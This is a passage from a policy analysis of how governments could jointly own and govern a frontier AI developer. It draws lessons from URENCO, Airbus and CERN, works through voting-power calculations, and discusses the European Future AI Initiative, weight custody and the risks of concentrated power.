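Each founder would receive one point on the curve, from f(1) for the first to f(9) for the ninth. Six points are enough to work out the whole curve, and the key is its value at x = 0. In Shamir's version, which uses arithmetic with remainders, someone with only five points learns nothing about the key. If the threshold were two countries, for example, the curve would be a straight line, and a country that knew only one point on it could not tell where the line crosses the vertical axis.

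The United States and its four intelligence partners would have five parts, one fewer than they would need to decrypt the weights, so they would also need the Netherlands, Germany, Japan or South Korea. Six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without the United States, but releasing the weights would be a major decision and require American votes.

Secret sharing protects weights in storage, but a data centre normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, where the American government could seize the weights while they were in use. Forethought therefore proposes putting kill switches in the data centres and giving the leaders of every founding country access to them. If each leader could use them alone, a country with 1 or 2 percent of the votes could shut down the whole project, which would be a stronger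 national veto than any in the voting rules.

The draft treaty includes neither the kill switches nor the division of the weights. It provides only that the organisation owns its models and that half of its computing power is in the United States and half in other founding countries. Under this draft, the allies would have to rely on their votes and the data centres they hosted.

### Bargaining with the United States

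The United States could develop AGI without partners, but Forethought gives reasons why it would accept limits in order to have them. Partners could help pay for the project. Forethought estimates that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Partners could also supply researchers who might not want to work for a purely American project, and guarantee deliveries of chips and chipmaking machines.

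Forethought also says the allies could threaten to withhold the machines, forbid their citizens to work on American AI, close their markets to it or start their own programme, which Forethought calls an "Airbus for AGI". A company like the one Tan and colleagues propose might therefore help its members get better terms in an American project, even if it never caught up with the leading labs.

The satellite negotiations give some reason to doubt Europe's bargaining power over AI. Forethought reports that the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat, but realised they lacked the technology and settled for the best terms they could get. Their position in AI is stronger in one respect, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, whereas the United States needed no European technology for its satellites. But a threat to withhold these machines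 would work best early, before the United States had enough chips to develop advanced AI alone.

Forethought advises democracies other than the United States to form a coalition before they talk to Washington. European countries did this in the 1960s, and the Americans found it faster than negotiating with each country separately.

### A public laboratory or shares for everyone

An AI laboratory with CERN's rules would have no equity for governments to divide. CERN's member states pay according to their national income, and each has one vote in the council however much it pays. The founding convention bars military work and requires CERN to publish its results. A laboratory that followed these rules would not need to guard its weights, but it also could not keep a dangerous model secret.

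Supporters of this approach see an advantage in having no product to sell. In its comments on a European "Frontier AI Initiative", a planned public-private non-profit, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argues that this form leaves researchers free to try risky ideas that companies neglect and protects them from the pressure to "release or perish". CFG also approves of the plan to hand over successful ventures once private investors can finance them. Governments would then pay for the early failures and might own no part of the successes, unless they had negotiated shares beforehand.

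Tan and colleagues think research consortia, including the proposed CERN for AI, have the wrong incentives for making products and too little access to capital. They point to publicly funded models that hardly anyone uses. The disagreement is mostly about the laboratory's purpose. Tan and colleagues have the better argument if governments want an alternative to American chatbots within a few years, but a non-profit makes more sense if they want to find a new kind of AI that nobody can sell yet.

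In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes leaving development to private companies. They would work within rules and security requirements set by their host government, and investors from all over the world would buy shares. He argues that this would be more practical than a new CERN or Intelsat if AGI is close, because the companies, the stock markets and the law already exist.

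This design most resembles today's Airbus. But a foreign government that simply bought shares in an American AI company would have no security agreement with the company or pact with other owners. It would share in the profits and could vote at shareholders' meetings. Its votes might have little effect, since founders of technology companies often keep shares with extra voting rights.

Buying influence would also be expensive. If an AI developer were worth, for illustration, $1 trillion, a 1 percent stake would cost $10 billion, far more than the reported price of a third of URENCO. The host government could also limit foreign shareholdings for security reasons, as Britain does at BAE Systems.

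### The European Future AI Initiative

One joint project has gone beyond a proposal. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as an open, non-profit research lab. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it should start work in the second quarter of 2027. The founders do not include Spain, which co-owns Airbus, or Britain, which co-owns URENCO and has left the European Union.

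EFAI resembles CERN more than Airbus. Its founders want it to go beyond large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and to do research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. They hope it will lead to new companies. CFG describes the Frontier AI Initiative in such similar terms that the two may be the same project under different names, but this is unconfirmed.

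The initiative will start with over 1 billion euros. Private founding partners have committed 800 million euros over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, and the American chipmaker AMD. The participating countries plan to contribute 100 million GPU-hours a year on public machines for five years. At the price Tan and colleagues use, about 1.50 dollars per GPU-hour, this would be worth 750 million dollars in total, roughly as much as the private contribution.

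That computing time equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. If the chips were like Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40 percent of their top speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year. This is a seventh of the level at which Forethought's draft treaty would require permission for a single training run. Newer chips would do several times more, but EFAI's researchers will have to divide the time among many experiments. EFAI could make discoveries with these resources, but it could hardly catch up with the largest developers by training bigger models.

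EFAI is meant to strengthen Europe's technological independence, but its partner AMD agreed in 2024 to buy the Finnish company Silo AI for 665 million dollars. Tan and colleagues cite this purchase as a case of foreign capture, because Silo had benefited from Finnish and European public supercomputers. EFAI is a non-profit, so nobody can buy it in the same way, but AMD or another foreign company could still buy the start-ups that come out of it.

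EFAI is due to have a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal form that the European Union created in 2022 for joint projects of at least three member states. The EDIC did not yet exist at EFAI's launch, when the Commission promised to speed up the approvals for it. The EDIC might run the lab itself or only manage the public contribution.

Under the 2022 law, an assembly of members takes the main decisions in any EDIC. Companies may join, but the member states must together have a majority of the votes, no matter how much the companies pay. The Commission takes part without a vote, but it can veto decisions about work funded by a centrally managed EU programme.

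Each EDIC's own statutes have to settle the rest, and EFAI's founders do not appear to have published theirs by early December. Several things are therefore still unknown:

- how the seven countries will divide their votes, and which decisions will need more than a simple majority
- whether Schwarz Digits and AMD will be voting members or only sponsors
- who will own the models and any shares in the start-ups
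- what a country can take with it if it leaves

Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that Piotr Sankowski, head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, sits on an advisory committee.

EFAI is committed to open science, so it will probably publish most of its models, and custody of the weights may rarely matter. But if some of the governments considered a model too dangerous to release, the founders would need a rule for deciding whether to keep it secret, and a secure place to store it.

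## Comparing unanimity, parity and weighted votes by calculation

The seven governments behind EFAI have not yet published how they will divide their votes. They can compare possible rules by listing every way the members might vote and counting how often a proposal passes.

A winning coalition is a set of members whose yes votes are enough to pass a proposal. A blocking coalition is a set of members who can stop a proposal by refusing, whatever the others do. In URENCO's Joint Committee, the only winning coalition is all three governments, and each government is a blocking coalition by itself.

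### Two measures of a voting rule

If n members each vote yes or no, there are 2ⁿ possible coalitions, from nobody to everybody. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, used this count to measure how easily a group can decide anything. A group's power to act is the share of all possible coalitions that win:

power to act = number of winning coalitions ÷ 2ⁿ

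The Banzhaf index measures the influence of a single member:

1. List every way the other members could vote. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these.
2. Count the cases in which the proposal passes if this member votes yes and fails if the member votes no. In those cases the member is decisive.
3. Divide the count by 2ⁿ⁻¹.

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, published the idea in 1946. Other researchers forgot it, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 (Felsenthal and Machover 2004, *Voting Power Measurement*).

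The table compares three voting rules for a group of three members. The parity rule works like the old EADS pact, in which France and Germany both had to agree and Spain's vote made no difference. The last column assumes that each member approves 80 percent of proposals, independently of the others.

| Rule | Power to act | How often each member is decisive | Proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
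| Unanimity | 1/8 | 1/4 | 51% |
| French-German parity | 2/8 | France and Germany 1/2, Spain never | 64% |
| Two votes out of three | 4/8 | 1/2 | 90% |

Members with a veto are decisive only half as often as members without one, because under unanimity a yes vote achieves nothing unless both of the others also vote yes. By the formula in Napel's *Voting Power* (2017), a member equally likely to vote yes or no gets the result it voted for 62.5 percent of the time under unanimity and 75 percent under majority rule.

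Coleman separated the power to prevent a decision from the power to bring one about. In a group of three under unanimity, any member can block every proposal, but switching its vote from no to yes would pass the proposal in only one of the seven combinations of votes that fail. Under majority rule, a member could reverse the result by switching its vote in half of the combinations that pass and half of those that fail. A government that mainly fears what its partners might do should therefore prefer unanimity, and one that mainly wants the group to act should prefer majority rule.

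A common version of the Banzhaf index hides this difference. *Calculating Power*, an online mathematics text, explains that this version divides each member's count by the total for all members. Three equal members therefore score a third each under both unanimity and majority rule, although their chances of getting anything passed are very different.

### How one vote shut Spain out

Before the 2007 reform, the EADS board had five French directors, five German directors and one Spanish director. Decisions needed seven votes, so the Spanish director could not break a tie between the French and the Germans. With a threshold of six, any two of the three countries could have won a vote together, and Spain would have been decisive as often as France or Germany despite having a fifth as many directors. A member's share of the votes can therefore be a poor guide to its influence. Negotiators who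 argue over seats should work out which combinations reach the threshold.

### Adding members

Unanimity becomes much harder as a group grows. The table shows the percentage of proposals that pass if each member again approves 80 percent of them independently:

| Members | Unanimity | Two thirds of members | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 90 | 90 |
| 7 | 21 | 85 | 97 |
| 9 | 13 | 91 | 98 |

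The figures in the two-thirds column go up and down because the number of votes required has to be rounded up to a whole number. Two out of three members is exactly two thirds, but a group of seven needs five votes, or about 71%.

Even if each of nine members approved 95 percent of proposals, only 63 percent would pass unanimously. But these figures depend heavily on members deciding independently, and governments with similar interests often like and dislike the same proposals. If nine members always agreed and approved 80 percent of proposals, 80 percent would pass under any of the three rules. If they decided independently, 13 percent would pass unanimously. The true figure for a group of allies presumably lies between the two.

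### Airbus: enough to block, too little to pass

France, Germany and Spain together own 25.7 percent of Airbus, but they have a larger share of the votes cast at a meeting that many other shareholders miss. In the Dutch regulator's register, AFM's *Airbus SE* lists 792.3 million shares at the end of 2025, carrying 787.2 million votes. The three states own about 204 million of these shares. Airbus (2022) counted 573 million votes at its annual meeting that year. If shareholders cast the same number today, the states would have 36 percent of them.

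France, Germany and Spain together have enough votes to block a change to the articles, which needs two thirds of the votes cast. Blocking a change takes just over 191 million votes, and the three states have about 13 million more than that. Without Spain, France and Germany would have only 172 million. If no other shareholder objected, Spain's small holding would be as necessary for blocking as either of the larger ones.

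The states could not change the articles by themselves. They would need nearly half of the votes that other shareholders cast, compared with about 22 percent for an ordinary decision. The other shareholders could not change the articles either if the states opposed it. Napel notes that supermajority rules often cause this kind of deadlock, which leaves the existing articles in place.

At normal turnout, the states' 36 percent would not necessarily stop a merger. According to Airbus, Dutch law requires two thirds of the votes for a statutory merger only if less than half of the voting capital is present. Otherwise a simple majority is enough, unless the merger also requires a change to the articles.

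The states' share of the vote may rise even if they buy no shares. In autumn 2026 Airbus started a multi-year buyback programme, and shares that the company holds in itself carry no votes. If it bought back a tenth of its capital from other owners and turnout stayed at about 73 percent, the three states would have 39 percent of the votes cast. France and Germany together would have just under the third they need to block a change without Spain.

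### A partner with 52 percent

Under a simple majority, a member with 52 percent of the votes decides every outcome, and the other members' votes never change it. Coleman's measure of the group's power to act is still one half, because half of all possible coalitions include the large member. The value is the same for three equal members under majority rule. Coleman's measure shows how easily a group can act, but the Banzhaf index is needed to show who controls it.

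A two-thirds rule gives the smaller members some influence. If one country has 52 percent of the votes and eight others have 6 percent each, the large country needs three allies, which bring it to 70 percent. Any six of the others can block it. The eight together have only 48 percent, so they cannot pass anything without the large country. Its vote is decisive 86 percent of the time, and each of the others' votes is decisive 8 percent of the time.

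The AI project that Forethought proposes also combines a 52 percent American stake with a two-thirds rule for major decisions. But buyers of the 23 percent on sale would get votes only if they were countries, so the result depends on which shares count:

| Shares that carry votes | American share of the votes | What the United States needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, because countries buy everything on sale | 52% | Another 14.7 percentage points; the eight other founders have 15 |
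| All except the 23 percent on sale | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Only those of the nine founders | 77.6% | Nothing |

If the 23 percent carries no votes and is left out of the total, the American share rises to 52 ÷ 77, just above two thirds. The United States could then take major decisions alone, as well as ordinary ones. The 23 percent could be left out if companies and individuals bought the shares, or on the first day, before anyone had bought them.

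The main text of the proposal prevents this with its second condition, which requires six of the nine founders to agree. The United States would need the support of five of the other eight, so any four of them could block it. If the United States had two thirds of the votes and each founder independently approved 80 percent of proposals, 75 percent of proposals would pass.

The draft treaty omits that condition. Its major decisions include amending the treaty and judging whether a country is in good standing, so the United States might be able to rewrite the agreement without any other member's consent. This is probably an oversight, since Forethought wants "meaningful constraints on US power" in the most important decisions and puts the American share of the votes at 52 percent. The drafters could fix this by restoring the second condition or by requiring two thirds of all equity, voting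 and non-voting.

### Bargaining before the vote

Coleman warned that such an analysis of the rules is no basis for predicting behaviour, although it can be a useful input to predictions. The United Nations Security Council, for example, has five permanent members with vetoes, and since its enlargement in the 1960s it has needed nine votes out of fifteen. Leaving abstentions aside, its power to act is 2.6 percent, down from 2.8 percent when it had eleven members and needed seven votes. Yet the Council adopts dozens of resolutions in most years, because its members negotiate the text first and often drop a draft that would fail.

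Voting records can therefore make a group look more united than it is. FlightGlobal reported that more than 99.9 percent of votes at the Airbus meeting of April 2025 backed another term for the chief executive, Guillaume Faury. None of the three states can have voted its whole stake against him, but the result does not show whether any of them had asked for something in return.

Side payments can also rescue a proposal that would otherwise fail. Suppose a new plant would be worth 10 million euros each to Britain and Germany but would cost the Netherlands 4 million. The Dutch would veto it. If Britain and Germany each paid the Netherlands 3 million, they would each gain 7 million and the Netherlands would gain 2 million, so all three could vote yes. The payment can also be made in work instead of cash. When Toulouse won final assembly of the A350 XWB, Hamburg received more work on the A320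 family.

Under majority rule, the payment would be unnecessary, but Britain and Germany could approve a plant that was worth 2 million to each of them and cost the Netherlands 10 million, a combined loss of 6 million. Under unanimity, the Netherlands could block the plant.

### What happens if nobody agrees

The effect of a voting rule depends heavily on the default outcome, which is what happens if the members fail to agree. Suppose that three governments have licensed an export for one year and decide by unanimity whether to change the default, and that each has an 80 percent chance of wanting the export to continue. If the licence expires unless all three renew it, the export continues 51 percent of the time. If the licence continues unless all three cancel it, the chance of cancellation is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, so the export continues 99 percent of the time.

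Founders who argue only about vetoes can therefore overlook the default, which is what happens when the partners do not agree. Under the Treaty of Almelo, the default stops an export but eventually allows a partner's own research to go ahead. A power index that counts only votes does not show this difference.

A government that refuses a proposal loses only that proposal if it expects its partners to stay, but it could lose the whole venture if they might leave. West Germany put this kind of pressure on the Dutch in the 1970s by warning that it might build its own enrichment plant, although the Dutch vote in the Joint Committee counted for as much as before.

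### The joint-decision trap

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf based an influential criticism of unanimity on the default, the outcome when members fail to agree. His paper *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988) compared West German federalism with the European Community. Governments that fail to agree in a one-off negotiation can usually go their own ways, but in a continuing joint programme the old policy still binds them all. A policy that once suited everyone may become wasteful, yet it survives as long as one government with a veto benefits from it. The Community's farm subsidies were a prominent example. Members can't easily abolish the veto either, because the governments that benefit from it would have to consent.

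URENCO meets much of this description. No partner may exploit the centrifuge commercially on its own, and all three must accept any amendment to the treaty. The failed sale of 2013 also fits the theory, since all three national sides were prepared to sell but the ownership did not change. However, the same partners agreed to expand the plant at Almelo, to build in the United States and to share their centrifuge maker with France, although unanimity slowed some of these decisions.

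Scharpf reconsidered the argument in 2006 and still thought it basically valid, but accepted that he had paid too little attention to the European Commission and the Court of Justice, which can sometimes change policy without every government's agreement. *The EU's Decision Traps* (2011), a collection edited by Gerda Falkner, describes other ways around a deadlock, such as moving a dispute to a body with different rules. These options help URENCO less than the European Union because URENCO's arbitrators cannot overrule a veto, so its governments have to rely more on side payments and threats.

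### How far apart the members are

George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that the number of veto players matters less than how far apart their preferences are. A veto player is anyone whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. On a hypothetical scale of export conditions from 0 (very loose) to 10 (very strict), West Germany might want 2, Britain 4 and the Netherlands 9. Each government prefers the option closest to its own position.

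If the current rule is at 6, West Germany will refuse to make it stricter and the Netherlands will refuse to loosen it. The same is true of every rule between 2 and 9. Britain's veto makes no difference, because any change that both West Germany and the Netherlands accept also brings the rule closer to what Britain wants. If the Dutch preferred 5 instead, only rules between 2 and 5 would be impossible to change. All three would agree to replace a rule at 1 with anything above 1 and below 3.

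This contradicts the earlier calculation, in which every additional member made agreement less likely. A ninth government with moderate views might make no difference to a group of eight, but a second government with extreme views could prevent a group of two from making decisions. Founders choosing partners would then do better to ask what each government wants than to keep the group small.

The difficulty is finding out what governments want. Steffen Ganghof, another political scientist, objected in 2003 that researchers struggle to measure preferences independently of the decisions they are trying to explain. If they place the Netherlands at 9 because it blocked an export, they can't use that position to explain why it blocked the export. Preferences also change, as Dutch policy did after the government fell in 1977.

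Vicki Birchfield and Markus Crepaz argued in 1998 that vetoes held by separate institutions tend to produce obstruction, while people who share responsibility in one body and meet face to face are more likely to compromise. The Joint Committee is such a body, but its members answer to different parliaments. The Dutch representative could have reached a compromise on Brazil's fuel in the committee and still lost the support of a coalition partner in The Hague.

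## Whether such pacts could govern a frontier AI developer

URENCO sold enriched uranium and EADS sold aircraft, products that take years to develop and then sell for decades. AI models are computer files that their developers replace within months. Some of the two firms' rules would still work for an AI developer, but others would need large changes.

### Secrecy

The operators of URENCO's plants run the centrifuges as black boxes and never see the design. An AI developer could keep its technology hidden more easily. It could hold the model weights in its own data centres and let the member governments query the model over a network, so no equipment would have to be located in their countries.

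Stolen weights are also easier to use than the centrifuge designs Khan took. Pakistan still had to buy parts, build the machines and learn to run them, while someone who steals weights needs only suitable chips. The operator of a power station learns nothing about centrifuges from URENCO's fuel, but a customer who collects enough answers from an AI model can train another model to imitate it, which engineers call distillation. The developer can limit how much an ordinary customer asks, but it would struggle to enforce that limit on a government that is one of its owners.

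The risk of a leak depends more on how many places hold the weights than on how many countries own them. Suppose again that each country has a 1 percent chance of a serious leak in any year. If seven countries each held a copy, the chance of at least one leak within five years would be about 30 percent, compared with about 5 percent if one country held the only copy. Forethought's divided encryption key would let several countries share custody without adding usable copies.

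Know-how is a separate problem, because researchers carry it in their heads. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay on what middle powers would need to build a frontier AI developer, describes recruitment from rival labs as "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". A new developer would need such recruits to catch up, and could hardly stop its own staff from leaving with what they knew. Leicht also warns that recruits may bring less knowledge in future, as American labs increasingly divide their secrets among separate teams.

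The Cardiff treaty's citizenship rule, which requires every government's consent, would make recruitment harder. Leicht estimates that a joint developer would need about 3,000 technical staff, many of them from American labs, so a committee of governments could not consider each case. CFG wants mixed-nationality research teams and strong protection for sensitive work. Governments could achieve both by agreeing on a vetting standard and leaving individual decisions to a security office, which could give each researcher only the secrets needed for the job.

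### Speed

URENCO's partners took two and a half years to agree on terms for supplying fuel to Brazil. Leicht thinks one frontier model would help a joint developer for only about three months. Even a 60-day delay, the longest Intelsat allowed, would use up two thirds of that time.

Tan and colleagues want their joint company to act as quickly and coherently as a single lab. CFG advises against consensus-based governance, citing earlier European ventures. Leicht proposes that each country appoint a senior official, a "project czar", to deal with the company but take no part in technical decisions.

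But speed is less important for decisions that nobody can undo. If a committee takes two months to decide whether to publish a model's weights, the developer may lose some sales. If it publishes dangerous weights, it can never recall the copies. Managers can withdraw a faulty update within hours. The founders could divide decisions like this:

| Decision | Can the partners undo it? | Who decides | If they cannot agree |
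|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | No | All governments | The weights stay secret |
| Giving weights to a government or company | Hardly | All governments | No transfer |
| Removing safeguards for one customer | Partly | All governments | The safeguards stay |
| A training run above an agreed size | Only the spending is lost if they stop it early | A supermajority, within 30 days | The run waits |
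| A new version of an approved model | Yes | Managers | Not applicable |
| Hiring, experiments and purchases within the budget | Mostly | Managers | Not applicable |
| An emergency shutdown | Yes | Any one government, for a few days | The model comes back |

The emergency shutdown is a weaker form of the kill switches that Forethought proposes. One government could stop a model that seemed dangerous, but would need its partners' support to keep it off.

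Large training runs are the hardest case. Governments have good reason to decide before a run starts, because the weights can be stolen or misused as soon as they exist. But waiting is expensive. Leicht puts the chips and data centres for a joint frontier developer at $275–300 billion, or about $6 billion a month over his four-year programme. A delay would lose less than that because the chips could do other work, but managers would still press the committee for quick approval.

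A fixed limit would also go out of date. CFG writes that the cost of developing frontier models rises by a factor of 3.5 each year. If the size of training runs grew at that rate, the successor to a run at a third of the limit would exceed the limit within a year, and the committee would soon be voting on routine work. If raising the limit required unanimity, one government could keep it low indefinitely. The founders could avoid this by having the limit rise each year unless a majority voted to hold it.

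Monetary limits, such as the 500 million euros above which EADS needed French and German consent, have the same weakness. According to Leicht, the American developer Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster of chips from xAI, a competitor. That is about 500 million euros every two weeks.

Forethought proposes that the founding countries vote on deploying models. A vote on every new version would mean voting several times a year. The countries could instead approve safety conditions for a whole class of models and let managers apply them. Managers would then be tempted to present a new model as an update of an old one, so someone outside the company would have to check their judgement.

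### Giving up rival projects

URENCO's partners each gave up a national centrifuge industry, but EFAI's founders have not announced plans to give up their national AI industries. When the French president and the Dutch prime minister launched EFAI in Paris in December 2026, they also announced projects by eight large companies. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity for "cutting-edge AI models". France and the Netherlands are therefore supporting private AI development alongside the joint lab.

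An exclusivity rule could keep seven governments from spreading their money over seven national models, even though the leading AI developers, which are private and mostly American, would carry on whatever a group of European governments agreed. The Treaty of Almelo didn't restrain American enrichment, which was just as dominant in 1970, but it stopped three partners from paying for three competing centrifuge industries and made each of them need the joint one.

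Private ownership is a more serious obstacle. The French government does not own Mistral, so it could not promise that Mistral would stop training its own models. It would have to forbid the work or buy the company. Leicht favours buying, and estimates that the useful half of the middle powers' AI industry would cost about $25 billion. Governments once had a cheaper opportunity to invest in OpenAI. Tan and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2021 that the company had looked for public money before it turned to profit-seeking investors, but "there was no interest".

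Governments could also limit the promise to one kind of technology, as in the Almelo treaty. EFAI plans to look beyond large language models, so its founders could leave language models to private companies and promise to exploit any new method only through the joint lab. Such a promise is weak, as West Germany showed when it offered the jet nozzle to Brazil. The boundary would be even harder to police in AI, since researchers combine methods freely and a new technique might improve an ordinary language model.

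An agreement among the partners would not protect them if an outside supplier cut them off. URENCO developed its own centrifuges, but a European AI developer would have to buy American chips. Leicht writes that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading AI model. The government's motive was domestic cybersecurity, and allied countries lost access as a side effect. It could restrict chips the same way. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in Paris that both the United States and China had begun to "restrict access to advanced technologies".

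Leicht suggests that the partners threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if the United States stops selling them chips, though he calls this a highly risky bet. He also expects the United States to tempt individual members away, perhaps by offering new data centres and an exemption from export controls. The Almelo rule that partners make agreements with other countries jointly would help by obliging a member to bring the American offer to the others, although a government determined to accept could still leave the pact.

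### Money

EFAI's resources are small beside the leading developers' spending. The table gives rough yearly amounts, with euros converted at the rate of July 2026:

| Item | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| EFAI's private founding money | 0.18 |
| EFAI's public computing time, at $1.50 per GPU-hour | 0.15 |
| Anthropic's rent for one cluster | 15 |
| Leicht's estimate for a joint frontier developer | 125 |

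EFAI's private money and computing time for all five years would cover about 40 days of Anthropic's rent, which is only one of that company's expenses. *The Moonshot* estimates the full cost at $500 billion over four years. Besides chips and data centres, this includes $65 billion for staff, some of whom would receive packages worth hundreds of millions each, and $80 billion for measures to maintain support among voters and regions, such as cheaper electricity. Leicht warns that the computing figures might be far off, and does not expect governments to pay.

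A cheaper lab might still succeed if it found a better method. Élysée presents EFAI as a research lab, so its founders don't need to match Anthropic's spending. Leicht replies that a company with far more chips would probably find such a method first. If frontier costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, the rate CFG gives, while EFAI's budget stayed level, the ratio of frontier costs to that budget would grow about 150-fold from the first year to the fifth.

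*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, prioritizes guaranteed access to foreign AI because a successful European frontier project would be so expensive. This would be the better use of limited money if foreign suppliers kept their promises, but the Fable shutdown suggests that even a friendly government might break its promises.

A project's cost also affects its voting rules. URENCO's partners could each afford a third of an enrichment plant. If EFAI's seven founders divided $500 billion equally, each would pay about $71 billion, most of Luxembourg's annual GDP. Governments would therefore contribute unequally to a large project, and German taxpayers might object if a country that paid a hundredth as much could veto a training run. Equal votes would be much easier to accept at EFAI's present size.

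Partners also have to keep paying. An enrichment plant earns money for decades, but an AI developer that misses one round of investment can fall behind permanently. The Treaty of Almelo bound its members for the first ten years. Leicht similarly proposes that governments commit most of their money, staff and computing time in advance, and that a country that leaves early lose what it has put in. EADS did nearly the opposite by giving Daimler the right to make the French side buy its shares after certain vetoes. An AI developer could not afford such an exit while it was still spending heavily.

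### Sites and staff in several countries

Governments that pay for an AI developer will want data centres and jobs at home, as the European Union's wider plans already show. *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the EU intends to invest 10 billion euros in seven large computing centres. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest, according to *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026). Greece, Portugal and Spain did not help found EFAI. If EFAI later needed those machines, it would have to rent them or offer their hosts a say.

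Spreading data centres across countries should cause less trouble than spreading aircraft factories. The A380 was delayed because wiring made in Hamburg did not fit the aircraft being assembled in Toulouse. Data centres can run identical software, and managers can move much of the work between sites over a network. If one site opens late, the others can still operate. Spreading them also makes economic sense because few regions could spare the 5–6 gigawatts of electricity that Leicht expects a frontier developer to need, roughly the output of five or six large nuclear reactors. Leicht would combine hosts with plentiful renewable or nuclear power, such as Spain and Finland, and choose some for how quickly they could build.

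Splitting a single large training run among seven countries would slow it down, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. If each government insisted on hosting a seventh of the chips, the developer might have no site large enough for its most ambitious model.

Staff could cause more of the problems that EADS had. If an AI developer absorbed seven national labs, their staff might be as attached to their own data and tools as the Hamburg engineers were to their old software. The flexible division of work that Tan and colleagues propose would reduce this risk. Their design would also limit the damage from some failures, because a lab that adapted the common model badly would spoil only its own country's version.

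Leicht rejects the existing labs' structures altogether and wants leaders chosen for exceptional research judgement. Yet the plan also divides its founding group of about seven people among the participating nationalities, which could revive the contest for top jobs that distracted EADS's managers while the A380's wiring problems developed. The founders would do better to give governments a say over security and sites, and leave appointments to a board that doesn't have to consider nationality.

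### Concentration of power

A very capable AI system could help its owner break into computers, watch a population or design weapons. Forethought says one of the main benefits of an international project is that it would prevent any one country from controlling such a system. It argues that each partner would demand safeguards for fear of the others, and that because few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, requiring several leaders to agree is safer than relying on one.

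Suppose each country's leader has a 10 percent chance of being someone who would misuse the developer, independently of the others. If one country controls it, the risk of misuse is 10 percent. If three countries must all agree, the risk is 0.1 percent. With nine equal members and majority rule, misuse would take at least five such leaders, and the risk is slightly below 0.1 percent. But if one of the nine has 52 percent of the votes and can decide alone, the risk is 10 percent again, which is why Forethought's extra conditions for major decisions matter.

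These figures are based on the assumption that leaders go bad independently of one another. But a war, a terrorist attack or an election wave across several countries could change many governments at once. Shared fear could also lead decent leaders to approve something they would normally refuse.

Vetoes are most useful when the partners' interests conflict. The Dutch government would refuse to let France use the developer's tools to attack Dutch computers, but it might gladly agree to use them against a country outside the pact, which has no vote. Governments could also cooperate against their own citizens. If seven interior ministries each wanted a model to search private messages, they could unanimously approve all seven requests.

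A joint monopoly would make such collusion harder to resist. Forethought wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without losing a race. It is easier for one company to comply with a government than for several competitors all to refuse, but competition gives customers, employees and critics somewhere else to go. However, private companies answer to the government where they are based, and the Fable case shows how quickly that government can act. Joint ownership divides power between states but reduces the number of separate developers.

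A host government could also ignore the pact and seize a data centre. It could use an AI model running there at once, unless its partners had disabled the model remotely. It would not need all the hardware, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A government that seized a URENCO plant, by contrast, would eventually need spare parts.

Founders could reply to these dangers in several ways:

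- **Dispersed hardware.** Placing chips in several countries prevents one host from taking over all future training. It protects a finished model less well, since every site that runs the model holds usable weights. The partners could make each site obtain a fresh electronic permission every day, so a seized site would soon stop working. This would depend on chips that even a government could not tamper with.
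- **Published rules.** The developer could publish what its models will refuse to do for anyone, including its owners. Citizens and outside countries could then recognise a breach if they learned of one. The rules would not reveal a secret version made for a government.
- **Parliamentary scrutiny.** The Dutch parliament delayed URENCO's sale to Brazil and obtained better terms, but it never saw the Joint Committee's papers. Each parliament could appoint a few members with security clearance to read its representative's votes. This would help least where the governing party dominated the committee of members.
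- **Outside audit.** Auditors could compare the models on the developer's computers with the list of approved ones, and examine the records of who had used them. To prevent a quiet agreement among the owners, they would need long fixed terms and a right to report to all the parliaments at once.

Auditing seems the most valuable of these measures against collusion, because the others work only if somebody discovers the collusion. But auditors can examine only what the developer controls. Once a government has its own copy of the weights, nobody outside that government can be sure how it uses them.

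### An intelligence service asks for a special model

Suppose that France, Germany and the Netherlands jointly own an AI developer. A French intelligence service asks it for a version of its model that will help break into computer systems, which the ordinary model refuses to do. The change would cost 5 million euros, and the service wants to keep the weights on its own computers.

Under rules copied from URENCO, the request would go as follows:

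1. The company asks the Joint Committee whether the treaty allows the work.
2. The committee must approve transfers outside the three countries, but the French service is inside one of them. The transfer rule therefore does not settle the matter.
3. Germany proposes a directive that forbids the company to make the model. A directive needs all three votes, so France blocks it.
4. Germany and the Netherlands point out that a government may use shared information only for the purposes of the collaboration, unless the partners agree otherwise. France probably cannot have the weights without their consent.
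5. France offers to leave the weights with the company and use the model over a network. It can now argue that it is buying a service and receiving no information, much as Britain could say that it was buying centrifuges for its submarine fuel.

URENCO's unanimity rule would therefore protect France's request as well as its partners' interests. The founders could close the gap by also requiring every government's consent to remove safeguards for any customer. If the partners disagreed, the safeguards would stay in place.

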